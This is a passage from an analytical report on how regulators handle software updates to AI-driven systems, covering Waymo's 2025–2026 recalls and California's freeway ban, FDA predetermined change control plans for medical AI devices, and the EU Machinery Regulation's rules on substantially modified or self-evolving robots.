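Waymo's freeway recall in June 2026 followed a similar course. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

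Waymo gave two causes. The cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, since in both cases the software applied a sensible priority at the wrong moment. Such faults are hard to find by testing one function at a time.

Waymo reported the defect on 12 June, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, and began updating the 3,871 affected vehicles four days later. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Cars started returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June all of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the new software.

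Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Later in November, Waymo filed a new recall for cars entering closed freeway lanes and another for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, including some with Waymo's newer sixth-generation system, which the June recall had not covered. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem before it filed, but it had no final fix for closed lanes, so it kept its cars off freeways.

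Waymo's recalls show how loosely the date of a filing relates to the date of a fix:

| Problem | What Waymo did, and when | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains across roads | Replaced the software from 7 November 2024 | 12 May 2025 |
| School buses | Installed a fix, 5–17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Freeway construction zones | Installed a fix, 16–29 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
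| Police hand signals | Installed a fix before filing | November 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | Stopped freeway service; final fix still in development | November 2026 |

The first row comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covered 1,212 vehicles. Anyone relying on recall notices would have learned of the problem six months after the corrected software came out.

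A recall can also begin with a limit on where the cars drive. In a 2026 recall over flooding, Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather limits by 20 April while it was still developing a remedy. NHTSA accepted the recall notice without a final remedy and told Waymo to describe one in an amended report.

Like Waymo, Amazon's Zoox has recalled robotaxi software. It issued a recall in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). NHTSA had recently called on companies to improve how their cars respond in emergencies. Robotaxis may rarely encounter smoke or a police officer's hand signals in ordinary driving, but they should expect both at an emergency.

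### California's permit power

On 11 November 2026, before Waymo's second freeway recall, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed the company's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

The state has this power because it requires a permit for driverless service. A company must tell the DMV what conditions its cars are designed to operate in, such as types of road and weather. The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, according to a letter to Waymo from the state's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxi passenger service (CPUC 2026). The company must submit an amended application for some later changes to its service.

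California's DMV restricted Waymo's driverless freeway operations after two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". It announced the restriction on 17 November, six days after it took effect (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

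The order has no end date and stays in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The order's effect on supervised tests is less clear. KQED says the order covers testing as well as service, but Potter reports, without naming the states, that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

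California's order took effect six days after the Route 101 incident. Waymo filed its federal recall on Thursday of the following week, according to The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving AI. The state could move quickly because the company needed its permission to operate and had to justify keeping it. In a federal recall, the maker normally decides that a defect exists, and a regulator that disagrees has to build a case.

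California's order applies only within the state, although Waymo also chose to suspend freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The state's permit power does not cover private cars with driver assistance, such as a Tesla on Autopilot, because they do not need a driverless permit. The DMV told KQED that the autumn incidents occurred after the May incidents had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. Either the evidence that allowed the cars to return was too weak or nobody had tested the right situations.

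### Fast fixes and untested remedies

The best argument for the US approach is speed. Waymo had its school bus fix in every car 18 days after deciding on it, including the time spent validating the software. If it had needed an authority's approval, the fleet might have kept the faulty version for longer. Wireless recalls also reach more vehicles than traditional ones, which depend on owners visiting a dealer, and a company that owns its whole fleet can update every vehicle.

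Delaying an update can also lead to deaths if the new software is safer in other respects. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if the true figure is lower, a rule that delayed every update for months could do more harm than some of the faults it caught.

However, a robotaxi company can avoid much of the danger of delay by reducing its service. Waymo took its cars off freeways the day after the May incidents, well before it had a fix. It could also have kept them away from Austin's school buses at the busiest times while someone checked the new software. A quick fix matters more for cars that people own, because a maker cannot easily stop two million owners from driving.

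The main argument against the system is that the public is exposed to faults before they are corrected. Children in Atlanta and Austin were getting on and off school buses while Waymo was still working out why its cars drove past stopped buses. Nobody was hurt in the incidents that Waymo linked to the defect, but no regulator had checked the August release beforehand.

NHTSA does not test a remedy before its release, and it does not have to find that the fix works before cars return to the road. In its June letter, the agency acknowledged Waymo's recall and asked the company to check that the details matched its records. An inadequate fix may go unnoticed until more violations or crashes occur. In the school bus case, almost a year passed before NHTSA opened its query. Earlier detection would require a statistical method for distinguishing a fleet that is getting worse from ordinary variation.

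Requiring approval of every update might not have prevented these incidents. A standard test with one stopped bus might have missed the fault, because the car misbehaved only when its software classified it as blocking the bus. But the first incidents showed which situation to test. NHTSA or an independent laboratory could then have tested the corrected software in many versions of that situation, with different streets, traffic and bus positions, before Waymo resumed normal service near schools. Checking only the remedies for known dangerous faults would be much cheaper than reviewing every release. California now has something close to this for freeways, although the company supplies the evidence.

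Such a check could have caught the remote worker's mistake only if it included remote workers. A recall remedy can consist of code, maps, staff procedures and limits on where the car goes, so testing the code alone covers only part of it.

### NHTSA's guidance docket

NHTSA has started to consider what companies should do after releasing an automated vehicle and before any recall. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for public comment on topics for new guidance about automated driving systems. One proposed chapter covers maintenance, fleet operations, continuous safety monitoring and "post-deployment enhancement", which would presumably include software updates. GlobalAutoRegs lists the topics in its summary of NHTSA's October presentation to the UN drafting group.

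Several other proposed chapters are relevant to the Waymo cases, including those on work zones, emergency responders, remote assistance and data reporting. Chapters on safety management systems and safety cases would bring US guidance closer to UN Regulation 185, although makers would not need federal approval of their safety cases.

NHTSA plans to publish draft chapters of the guidance one at a time and combine them later. It is accepting comments on the topics until 31 July 2027 and may extend the deadline. The guidance will be voluntary, so a company could ignore the chapter on updates and still release new software legally.

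## Approving medical device changes in advance

Unlike American carmakers, medical device makers often need permission before they release new software, because each FDA authorisation covers the version the agency reviewed. A company that retrains its model every few months could have to apply repeatedly. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a company to describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews along with the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

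### When a change needs a new application

The ordinary rule depends on how the device reached the market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA). Many others go through 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. A third route, De Novo, is for lower-risk devices that have no predicate.

The maker of a 510(k) device must submit it again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. The rule for PMA devices is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. Makers record smaller changes in their own files, and makers of PMA devices also report them periodically to the agency, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). As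 under UN Regulation 156, the company proposing a change is the first to judge how significant it is.

This rule is a poor fit for retraining. A company usually retrains a diagnostic model to make it more effective, so it can hardly deny that the new version could significantly affect effectiveness. If it retrains every quarter, it may need four submissions a year. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on the principles behind such plans, attributes the difficulty to a fixed approval process designed on the assumption that a system will stay the same throughout its life.

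Many makers avoid the problem by not updating their models. More than 1,500 devices that use machine learning had received FDA authorisation by June 2026, and those on the market are generally locked, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale. But a locked model can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. The rule may therefore discourage the updates that would keep a device working well.

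### The exception in section 515C

Congress created the exception by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot get an unsafe or ineffective device onto the market by promising to improve it later. A device cleared under 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes.

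The section limits how competitors can use a changed device as a predicate. Suppose the FDA clears a scanner's software and the maker then updates it four times under a plan. Another company that wants to use the software as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, because the agency has never reviewed the fourth update itself. The updated version can become a predicate only after a new 510(k) review.

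In December 2024 and again in August 2025, the FDA issued guidance on how to write a plan. According to a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the 2025 guidance keeps the same three parts and applies to all three routes to market. The guidance is not binding, but a maker has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it.

### Describing the changes

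The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker intends to make and the performance it expects afterwards. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so an entry such as "improve the model over time" would be too vague.

The agency lists three types of change that may be suitable for advance approval. A maker could retrain the model on new data of the same kind to improve its accuracy. It could let the device accept new inputs, such as images from another brand of scanner or the patient's age. Or it could adapt the device to a group of patients within the population the device already serves, once it has enough data about them.

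A plan cannot include changes to the device's intended use. The FDA also expects that most changes to the indications for use, which state the condition and patients the device is for, will be unsuitable because they would be hard to assess in advance. Some changes may be too risky to include in a plan for any device. Minor changes that never needed an application do not belong in a plan either.

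The guidance illustrates these limits with six hypothetical devices. Five of them appear here, and the sixth, a patient monitor, is worked through below.

| Device | Change the maker could make under its plan | Change that needed a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on two more smartphones with suitable cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version to patients |
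| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at some sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Ultrasound assistant for shoulder scans | Retraining that makes it better at finding abnormalities | Claiming better results for a subgroup of children |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes and working with more X-ray machines | Also detecting pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung |
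| Imaging system sold with a drug | Processing images 20% faster | Using a new dose of the drug, or data from patients outside the intended population |

The feeding tube case shows how strict the limits are. The maker trained the pneumothorax function on the same collection of X-rays, and it was as accurate as the original function. The new function still needed a new application because the plan did not mention pneumothorax.

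### Testing and releasing the changes

The second part of the plan, the modification protocol, has four components that set out how the maker will develop, test and release each change.

- Data management covers how the maker will collect new data and keep the test cases away from the people who train the model. The maker must also define its reference standard, the best available evidence of what was really wrong with each patient.
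- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what will prompt a new round, such as a certain amount of new data or signs that the incoming data have shifted.
- Performance evaluation covers the tests, the statistics and the results that a new version must achieve.
- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what they are told and how the maker will monitor it.

Under the protocol, the maker compares each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. The comparison with the original prevents a gradual decline. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, five updates could all pass and still lower accuracy by ten points in total.

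If the maker keeps using the same test cases, its engineers may learn which kinds the model gets wrong and adjust it to do well on those cases. The score would then rise by more than the device had improved. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and describes how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, an update that accepts images from more scanners and one that retrains the model to raise fewer false alarms may each be safe alone, but together they could cause the model to miss disease on the new scanners. The assessment must also cover effects on the rest of the device, including its hardware.

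### A retrained patient monitor

The FDA's first hypothetical device monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when their heart rate, blood pressure or other signs become unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the new version must produce significantly fewer of them, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must not fall more than a set margin below the original's.

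The guidance leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points. The maker runs both versions on recordings of n emergencies. If g is the number that only the new version detects and l the number that only the original detects, the change in sensitivity is

d = (g − l) / n

and its standard error, a measure of how much d might vary by chance, is approximately

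√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

Suppose the original version detects 900 of 1,000 emergencies and the new version detects 895. The new version catches 15 that the original missed but misses 20 that the original caught. Sensitivity has fallen by half a percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.7. Even a loss of 1.7 points is within the margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker can release the update, tell users about it and record what it did, without sending the FDA anything first.

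Suppose instead that there are only 100 emergencies, and the original detects 90 and the new version 89. Only the new version detects two of the emergencies, and only the original detects three others. The interval now runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 3.4. The new version may be just as good, but the maker has not shown this and so cannot release the update.

In another FDA example, a retrained model can unexpectedly predict that a patient will become unstable, and the maker wants to advertise this. The maker needs a new application because its plan contained no method for testing predictions. This requirement is sensible because doctors might treat a patient differently based on a prediction, and a wrong one could lead to unnecessary treatment.

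### When a test fails

If a change fails a test, the plan should commit the maker to recording the failure and not making the change. The maker may test again if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. This exception is reasonable, but the maker does the investigating, and a company that has spent months on an update has a reason to look for an excuse to repeat the test.

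A maker that departs from the protocol may also be unable to release an update, even if the model performs well. In the ventilator example, the maker used a different reference standard because it could not use the one it had promised. The FDA concludes that the maker would need a new application. A device sold after being changed in breach of its plan would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the agency could seize it or seek a court order to stop sales.

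A maker will usually need the FDA's permission to change the plan as well. Otherwise, the maker could loosen the acceptance criteria whenever an update failed to meet them.

### What users learn

The FDA recommends that makers state in a device's labelling, which includes its instructions, that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. Users should know that they may have to install updates, and that an update may change the device's performance, its inputs or how they use it. After a change, the maker should describe what it did, which data it used and how the device now performs. It should not describe planned changes as if they had already happened.

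Most of this is a recommendation, but section 515C lets the FDA require labelling that users need to use the device safely. The agency can also require a maker to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

The public can also read about plans in the summaries that accompany FDA decisions. The FDA recommends that the summaries list the planned changes, the tests and the required results, but makers can leave out trade secrets. A doctor may therefore learn that a model has changed without being able to check whether the test was demanding.

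### Automatic changes and changes at one site

The guidance covers devices that update themselves, a process the FDA calls continuous learning. The plan must state which changes will happen automatically and which need a person to act or decide. The agency says it will consider automatic changes but that they are more complex. It suggests that makers limit how far an update can go and advises them to discuss such plans with its reviewers before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes the 2025 guidance as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

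The maker must also state in its plan whether every device will receive the same change. For example, a hospital with many elderly patients might benefit from a model adapted to them. The maker would have to explain which local conditions justify a separate version, and the labelling should describe changes specific to the user's site.

Testing is harder in these cases. A maker can spend months collecting patient cases from many hospitals to test one global update. A single hospital may have too few to show its own version is safe, as in the example with 100 emergencies. If the device also updates itself every night, software will have to decide whether each version passes, perhaps with no doctor checking the result.

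Some developers use another AI model as a judge to score a system's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance on plans sets no standard for validating such judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggested that makers could retest modified devices on benchmarks, and asked how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another system. It did not say what evidence a maker needs when a judge has selected the update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes confirming these changes with an independent clinical evaluation. That would make the plan safer but remove much of the advantage of automatic updates.

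### A real update to lung software

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that Fibresolve's maker, Imvaria, made under that plan. Some of the paper's authors work for Imvaria.

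The first version used a neural network that analyzed only the scan. The second adds a network of a different design that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the results of both. If a patient's lung capacity is missing, the software uses the old version, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the test. A plan can evidently permit a large technical change as long as the device keeps the same purpose.

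The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version identified 37 of the 83, and the old one identified 34. The new version also correctly ruled out the disease in slightly more of the other patients. Measured sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. The plan required the maker to show that sensitivity had not dropped by ten points or more, so the update passed.

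The results are reasonable evidence that the new version is no worse on these patients, but they do not show that it is better. The margin was also wide for a test with such low sensitivity. With enough patients, a version that found 32% of cases could pass against an original that found 41%, even though it would miss more than a fifth of the patients the original had caught.

Another weakness is that the comparison used the same 300 patients who had provided the evidence for the original version. This made the comparison fair, because both versions were tested on identical cases. But the patients' records dated from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison could not show how the software performs on patients and scanners in 2026.

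### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have an authorised plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA databases and found 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which uses data up to April 2026, counts 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Adding those 22 to the 28 from 2024 would give 50 in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three.

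The studies may have searched different records. In the radiology study, the FDA's database and the summary for the individual device did not match in 9 of 34 cases, and the researchers had to settle each one by hand. It is therefore hard to say whether the true share of devices with plans is nearer one in twenty or one in six. Hospitals buying devices may also struggle to tell which ones have plans.

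Dabek and colleagues also examined what the public documents disclosed about each plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports the results:

- 90% listed the planned changes
- 83% described the protocol for making them
- 74% explained how the maker would notify users
- 72% mentioned an impact assessment.

Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions. Only 30% used direct correspondence and 33% used a notice in the device's interface, which a busy doctor is more likely to see. Some makers used more than one method.

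The radiology study scored summaries from 0 to 8 for completeness, and the average was 5. None disclosed continuous monitoring of performance or a threshold of data drift that would trigger retraining. The makers may have given these details to the FDA and kept them out of the public summary, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone would notice a device getting worse.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. Uptake may be low because a maker has to know years ahead what it will want to change, or because some companies do not intend to retrain their models. The FDA is unlikely to make the ordinary route much easier, since it recently refused a petition for a 510(k) exemption for software that detects signs of disease on scans.

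### What recalls show

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause.

These figures suggest that premarket review misses some faults that appear soon after sale. They do not show how many faults came from updates. Few of the devices had plans, so the figures also cannot show whether plans make devices safer. A better study would compare the recall rates of similar devices with and without plans and identify the software version that caused each fault.

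Recalls also miss gradual declines in performance. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture these declines because makers do not have to report them.

### Surgical robots and other moving devices

Most of the evidence about plans comes from software that analyses images. Of the 28 plans in the 2024 count, 15 were for radiology devices, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. The counts group devices by medical specialty, so they do not show whether any surgical robot has a plan. None of the FDA's six hypothetical devices moves, and the ventilator software only recommends settings for a person to enter.

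*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, recommends plans for approving changes in advance in digital surgery, particularly for moderate- and high-risk technologies. It warns that without such plans, repeated applications could delay improvements that would help patients.

A robot would be harder to test than Fibresolve. Software that reads a stored CT scan does not change the scan, so its maker can test a new version on thousands of old cases. If a new version makes a surgical robot move a needle differently, the tissue also moves differently, and old recordings no longer show what the robot's camera would see. The maker would need simulations, physical models or supervised operations. The FDA recommends that tests of software that drives hardware include the effect on the hardware, and asks whether tests on a database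 are enough. A plan for a surgical robot would probably have to allow fewer changes than one for software that reads scans, or require far more expensive tests, especially if the robot could modify itself.

### The update problem

Before the FDA had worked out its plans in detail, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen (2019) criticised the idea in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*. They described an "update problem" that a regulator faces after finding an algorithm safe and effective. If the regulator authorises only the version it reviewed, patients lose the benefit of further learning, and the algorithm may become less reliable as the world changes. If the regulator lets the algorithm keep learning, its evidence may no longer apply to the version that patients encounter.

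They argued that regulators should put less effort into plans for future changes and more into continuous monitoring and risk assessment. Regulators should focus on whether the algorithm works on new data and treats similar patients similarly. Changes in its parameters are only a rough guide to this, since a locked algorithm can fail on new patients and an adaptive one can become more reliable. In a 2020 article that the FDA's guidance cites, the same four scholars added that regulators should look at the whole system, including the people who use the device.

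The main objection to monitoring is that it finds a bad update only after patients have been exposed to it, while a test under a plan can stop the update before then. Monitoring also depends on learning the correct diagnosis, which may take months or require a biopsy. The Fibresolve study had surgical tissue for 94.7% of patients, but ordinary hospitals would not operate on everyone just to check the software.

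The FDA's approach partly addresses the criticism. A modification protocol should describe monitoring after release, and signs of drift can be a reason to retrain. But the agency still requires the maker to specify changes in advance. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue that makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate the changes they will need, and that advance plans cannot accommodate a diagnostic model that keeps learning from new data.

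Babic and colleagues were right that a locked model is not necessarily safe, but that does not make advance testing less useful. A maker could test the changes it foresees and monitor the device for unforeseen problems. In practice, the monitoring seems to be weaker than the testing, judging by its absence from the radiology summaries.

### Device changes in the EU and Japan

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class. Under the Medical Device Regulation, an update to an AI model may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues say that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead makers to sell devices with static models. One co-author works for Philips, a medical device maker, but the complaint is consistent with the pattern of locked models in the United States.

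The EU threshold is also less clearly defined. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the main guidance on changes covers only devices that still rely on certificates from before the current regulation. Makers of other devices manage changes through their quality systems, under their notified body's supervision. Two makers with different notified bodies could therefore get different answers about similar updates.

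In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the Medical Device Regulation. A maker would submit its plan with the original application, much as in the United States. The EU AI Act already permits changes that a provider has defined in advance, but the Medical Device Regulation has its own rules. The proposal would also create regulatory sandboxes, where makers and regulators could test adaptive algorithms for a limited time under an agreed plan.

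In late August 2026, the reform was still going through the legislature, and the European Parliament's public health committee had suggested amendments in a draft report. Freyer and colleagues support the plans but want official guidance on how to write them, and on the evidence and monitoring that makers need for changes outside a plan. They also warn, based on US experience, that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

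Japan has had a similar scheme, known as IDATEN, since September 2020. A maker submits a plan for future changes, and the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency reviews it. Once the authorities have confirmed the plan, the maker can make a planned change by notifying them instead of applying for approval of a modified device. The scheme is open to medical devices in general, including those with AI.

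Notification gives the Japanese authorities a record of changes as makers introduce them. An American maker following its plan for a 510(k) device records the change in its own files, and the FDA may not receive a summary until the maker next applies for something else. If several patients were harmed in the meantime, the FDA might have to ask the company which version of the model had been running.

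## When a changed robot counts as a new product

No regulator approves factory arms, warehouse robots or humanoids the way the FDA authorises medical devices. In the European Union, a maker usually assesses its own robot before sale and declares that it meets the law. If someone later changes the robot enough, EU law treats it as a new product, and whoever changed it must repeat the assessment.

The main rules are in the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission says it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive.

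### Which robots the Machinery Regulation covers

The regulation covers machines with a drive system and at least one moving part, which includes most robots in factories and warehouses. It does not apply to machines designed for military or police use, or to research machines for temporary use in laboratories.

The regulation probably covers only some of the risks of delivery robots that travel on pavements. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, it covers road vehicles that need no type approval, except for the risks of travelling on public roads. It would therefore apply to the risk of a lid trapping a customer's fingers, but probably not to the risk of a collision with a car.

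The regulation excludes household appliances covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, probably including robot vacuum cleaners. A home humanoid is harder to classify because it may do the same chores as an appliance but could seriously hurt someone by falling over.

### What makes a change substantial

To count as a substantial modification, a change has to meet all of these conditions:

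- Someone makes it by physical or digital means. A retrained control model can count, and so can a new gripper.
- It happens after the machine has gone on the market or entered service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

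Suppose a company retrains a warehouse arm to work faster, and the arm now takes 0.5 seconds to stop instead of 0.3. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second would get 32 centimetres closer before it stopped. If the company had to add a laser scanner and connect it to the arm's safety controller, the change would be substantial, provided the arm's maker had not planned for the change. It probably would not be substantial if the company only had to move an existing fence back.

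The last condition works less well for dangers that no guard can prevent. For example, an update might make a humanoid grip too hard when it helps an elderly person out of a chair. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model, which is neither a new guard nor a way to keep the robot stable. Unless a software limit on force counts as a protective device, the update may fall outside the definition even though it could break someone's wrist. A recital refers more broadly to "new significant protective measures", but it cannot override the article.

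The wording on stability may cover more changes to legged robots than to static equipment such as a steel storage rack, because a humanoid relies on software to stay upright by constantly adjusting its joints. If an update let the robot carry heavier boxes and it then needed a new balance controller, that controller might count as an additional measure to ensure stability, since the regulation does not require the measure to be physical.

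The condition about planning means that many of the maker's own updates do not count as substantial. The definition does not state when the maker must have planned an update, so a maker could argue that it plans every update it writes and that none can ever be substantial. A more plausible reading is that the maker must have foreseen the update before sale, because under another recital the original risk assessment should cover software updates foreseen at that time. The FDA's change control plans work similarly, but a robot maker needs no authorisation for its plans for ordinary updates.

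### Who becomes the manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a robot takes on the legal duties of its manufacturer. It must assess the robot, prepare the technical documentation and declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies. If the robot is part of a production line, these duties cover only the machines whose safety the change affects.

A warehouse that installs another company's control model on its robot arms could therefore become their manufacturer. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, whether or not the product needs new guards.

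People who modify their own robots at home for their own use do not become manufacturers. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* also describes this exception. Under it, a hobbyist could install an untested control model from the internet without having to assess the result.

The regulation is written for modifications carried out by a person or company. If a robot saves a dangerous new skill by itself, it is unclear who has modified it. For such cases, the regulation mainly requires the original maker to anticipate what the robot might learn.

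### What the maker must foresee

The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise over the machine's life. For a robot designed to operate with some autonomy, these include hazards the maker can foresee from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. A company selling an arm that learns new grasps must consider what would happen if the arm picked up a knife or swung a heavy load over a walkway. It has no similar duty to assess changes that it neither intended nor could have foreseen.

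The regulation also restricts the robot's learning. The maker must define the limits of the safety functions and prevent the robot and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the robot is learning. The control system of a robot with self-evolving behaviour must not cause it to act outside its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the robot at all times.

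These restrictions apply whether or not the maker releases new software, so they cover some changes that an approval rule for updates would miss. They are easiest to apply to a caged robot arm, because an engineer can mark its movement space on the floor. A humanoid that learns chores from videos has no clearly defined task. Its maker could define it as "helping around the house", which would rule out very little.

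The regulation requires machines to identify the software they need to operate safely and to collect evidence when someone modifies their software or configuration. It also requires a log of uploaded safety software versions, which must be available for five years after each upload. Robots with self-evolving behaviour must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for one year. Authorities can use both records to check compliance.

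ABB's *What machine builders need to know about the EU Machinery Regulation* says that a new European standard, EN 50742, calls for a record of the latest intervention in each category, such as safety parameters and safety software. An inspector could use these records to identify which person-detection software was running at the time of an accident, but the five-year log might not show which version of the grasping model the robot had used.

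### Third-party checks for "self-evolving behaviour"

Makers can assess most machines themselves. For the categories in Part A of the regulation's first annex, they must involve a notified body, as the makers of many medical devices do. Part A includes safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines with such systems built in.

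These categories cover only systems that perform a safety function, which means protecting people from a risk, for example by using a camera to stop a robot arm when someone approaches. A model that chooses how to grasp a box normally has no safety function, so its maker can retrain it without a notified body. When a machine contains a self-evolving safety system, the notified body assesses only that system, according to *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), guidance from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery. The resulting type-examination certificate is valid for up to five years.

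Makers therefore have a reason to use a conventional safety controller to stop the robot and machine learning only for its tasks. This is often good engineering too, because a simple controller is easier to test. But it is harder with a humanoid, which may fall on someone if the controller cuts its power.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term can be read narrowly, to cover only systems that keep learning in use, or broadly, to cover any safety function developed with machine learning, even if the model is now locked.

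The regulation's text gives some support to the narrow reading. The word "evolving" suggests ongoing change. A recital excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving", and a locked model cannot learn once it is in the robot. The regulation also refers to hazards from evolving behaviour during a machine's life and to changes during its learning phase, and these references would make little sense for a model that stopped learning before sale.

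Intertek (2025), which sells testing and assurance services, argues for the broad reading. It says the rule should depend on a system's capacity for adaptive behaviour rather than on when the system learned, and so should cover a pre-trained neural network that monitors equipment for anomalies. Intertek cites "expert interpretations" without naming them, and the broad reading would increase the need for its services.

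However, Intertek's argument has some support in the regulation. According to one recital, the rule exists because these systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems. A locked neural network can be just as opaque as one that is still learning. The recital that excludes software incapable of learning also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A trained network is not quite programmed that way, so it does not clearly fall within the exclusion.

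The wording seems to favour the narrow reading, while the reasons for the rule favour the broad one. The practical effect depends on the type of safety system:

| Safety system | If only learning in use counts | If any machine learning counts |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program, built into an arm, that limits its speed | No notified body needed | No notified body needed |
| Locked model, built into a humanoid, that limits its force near people | No notified body needed | Notified body required |
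| Locked model in a protective device that detects people | Notified body required unless harmonised standards fully cover the device | Notified body required |
| The same device, if it keeps learning in use | Notified body required | Notified body required |

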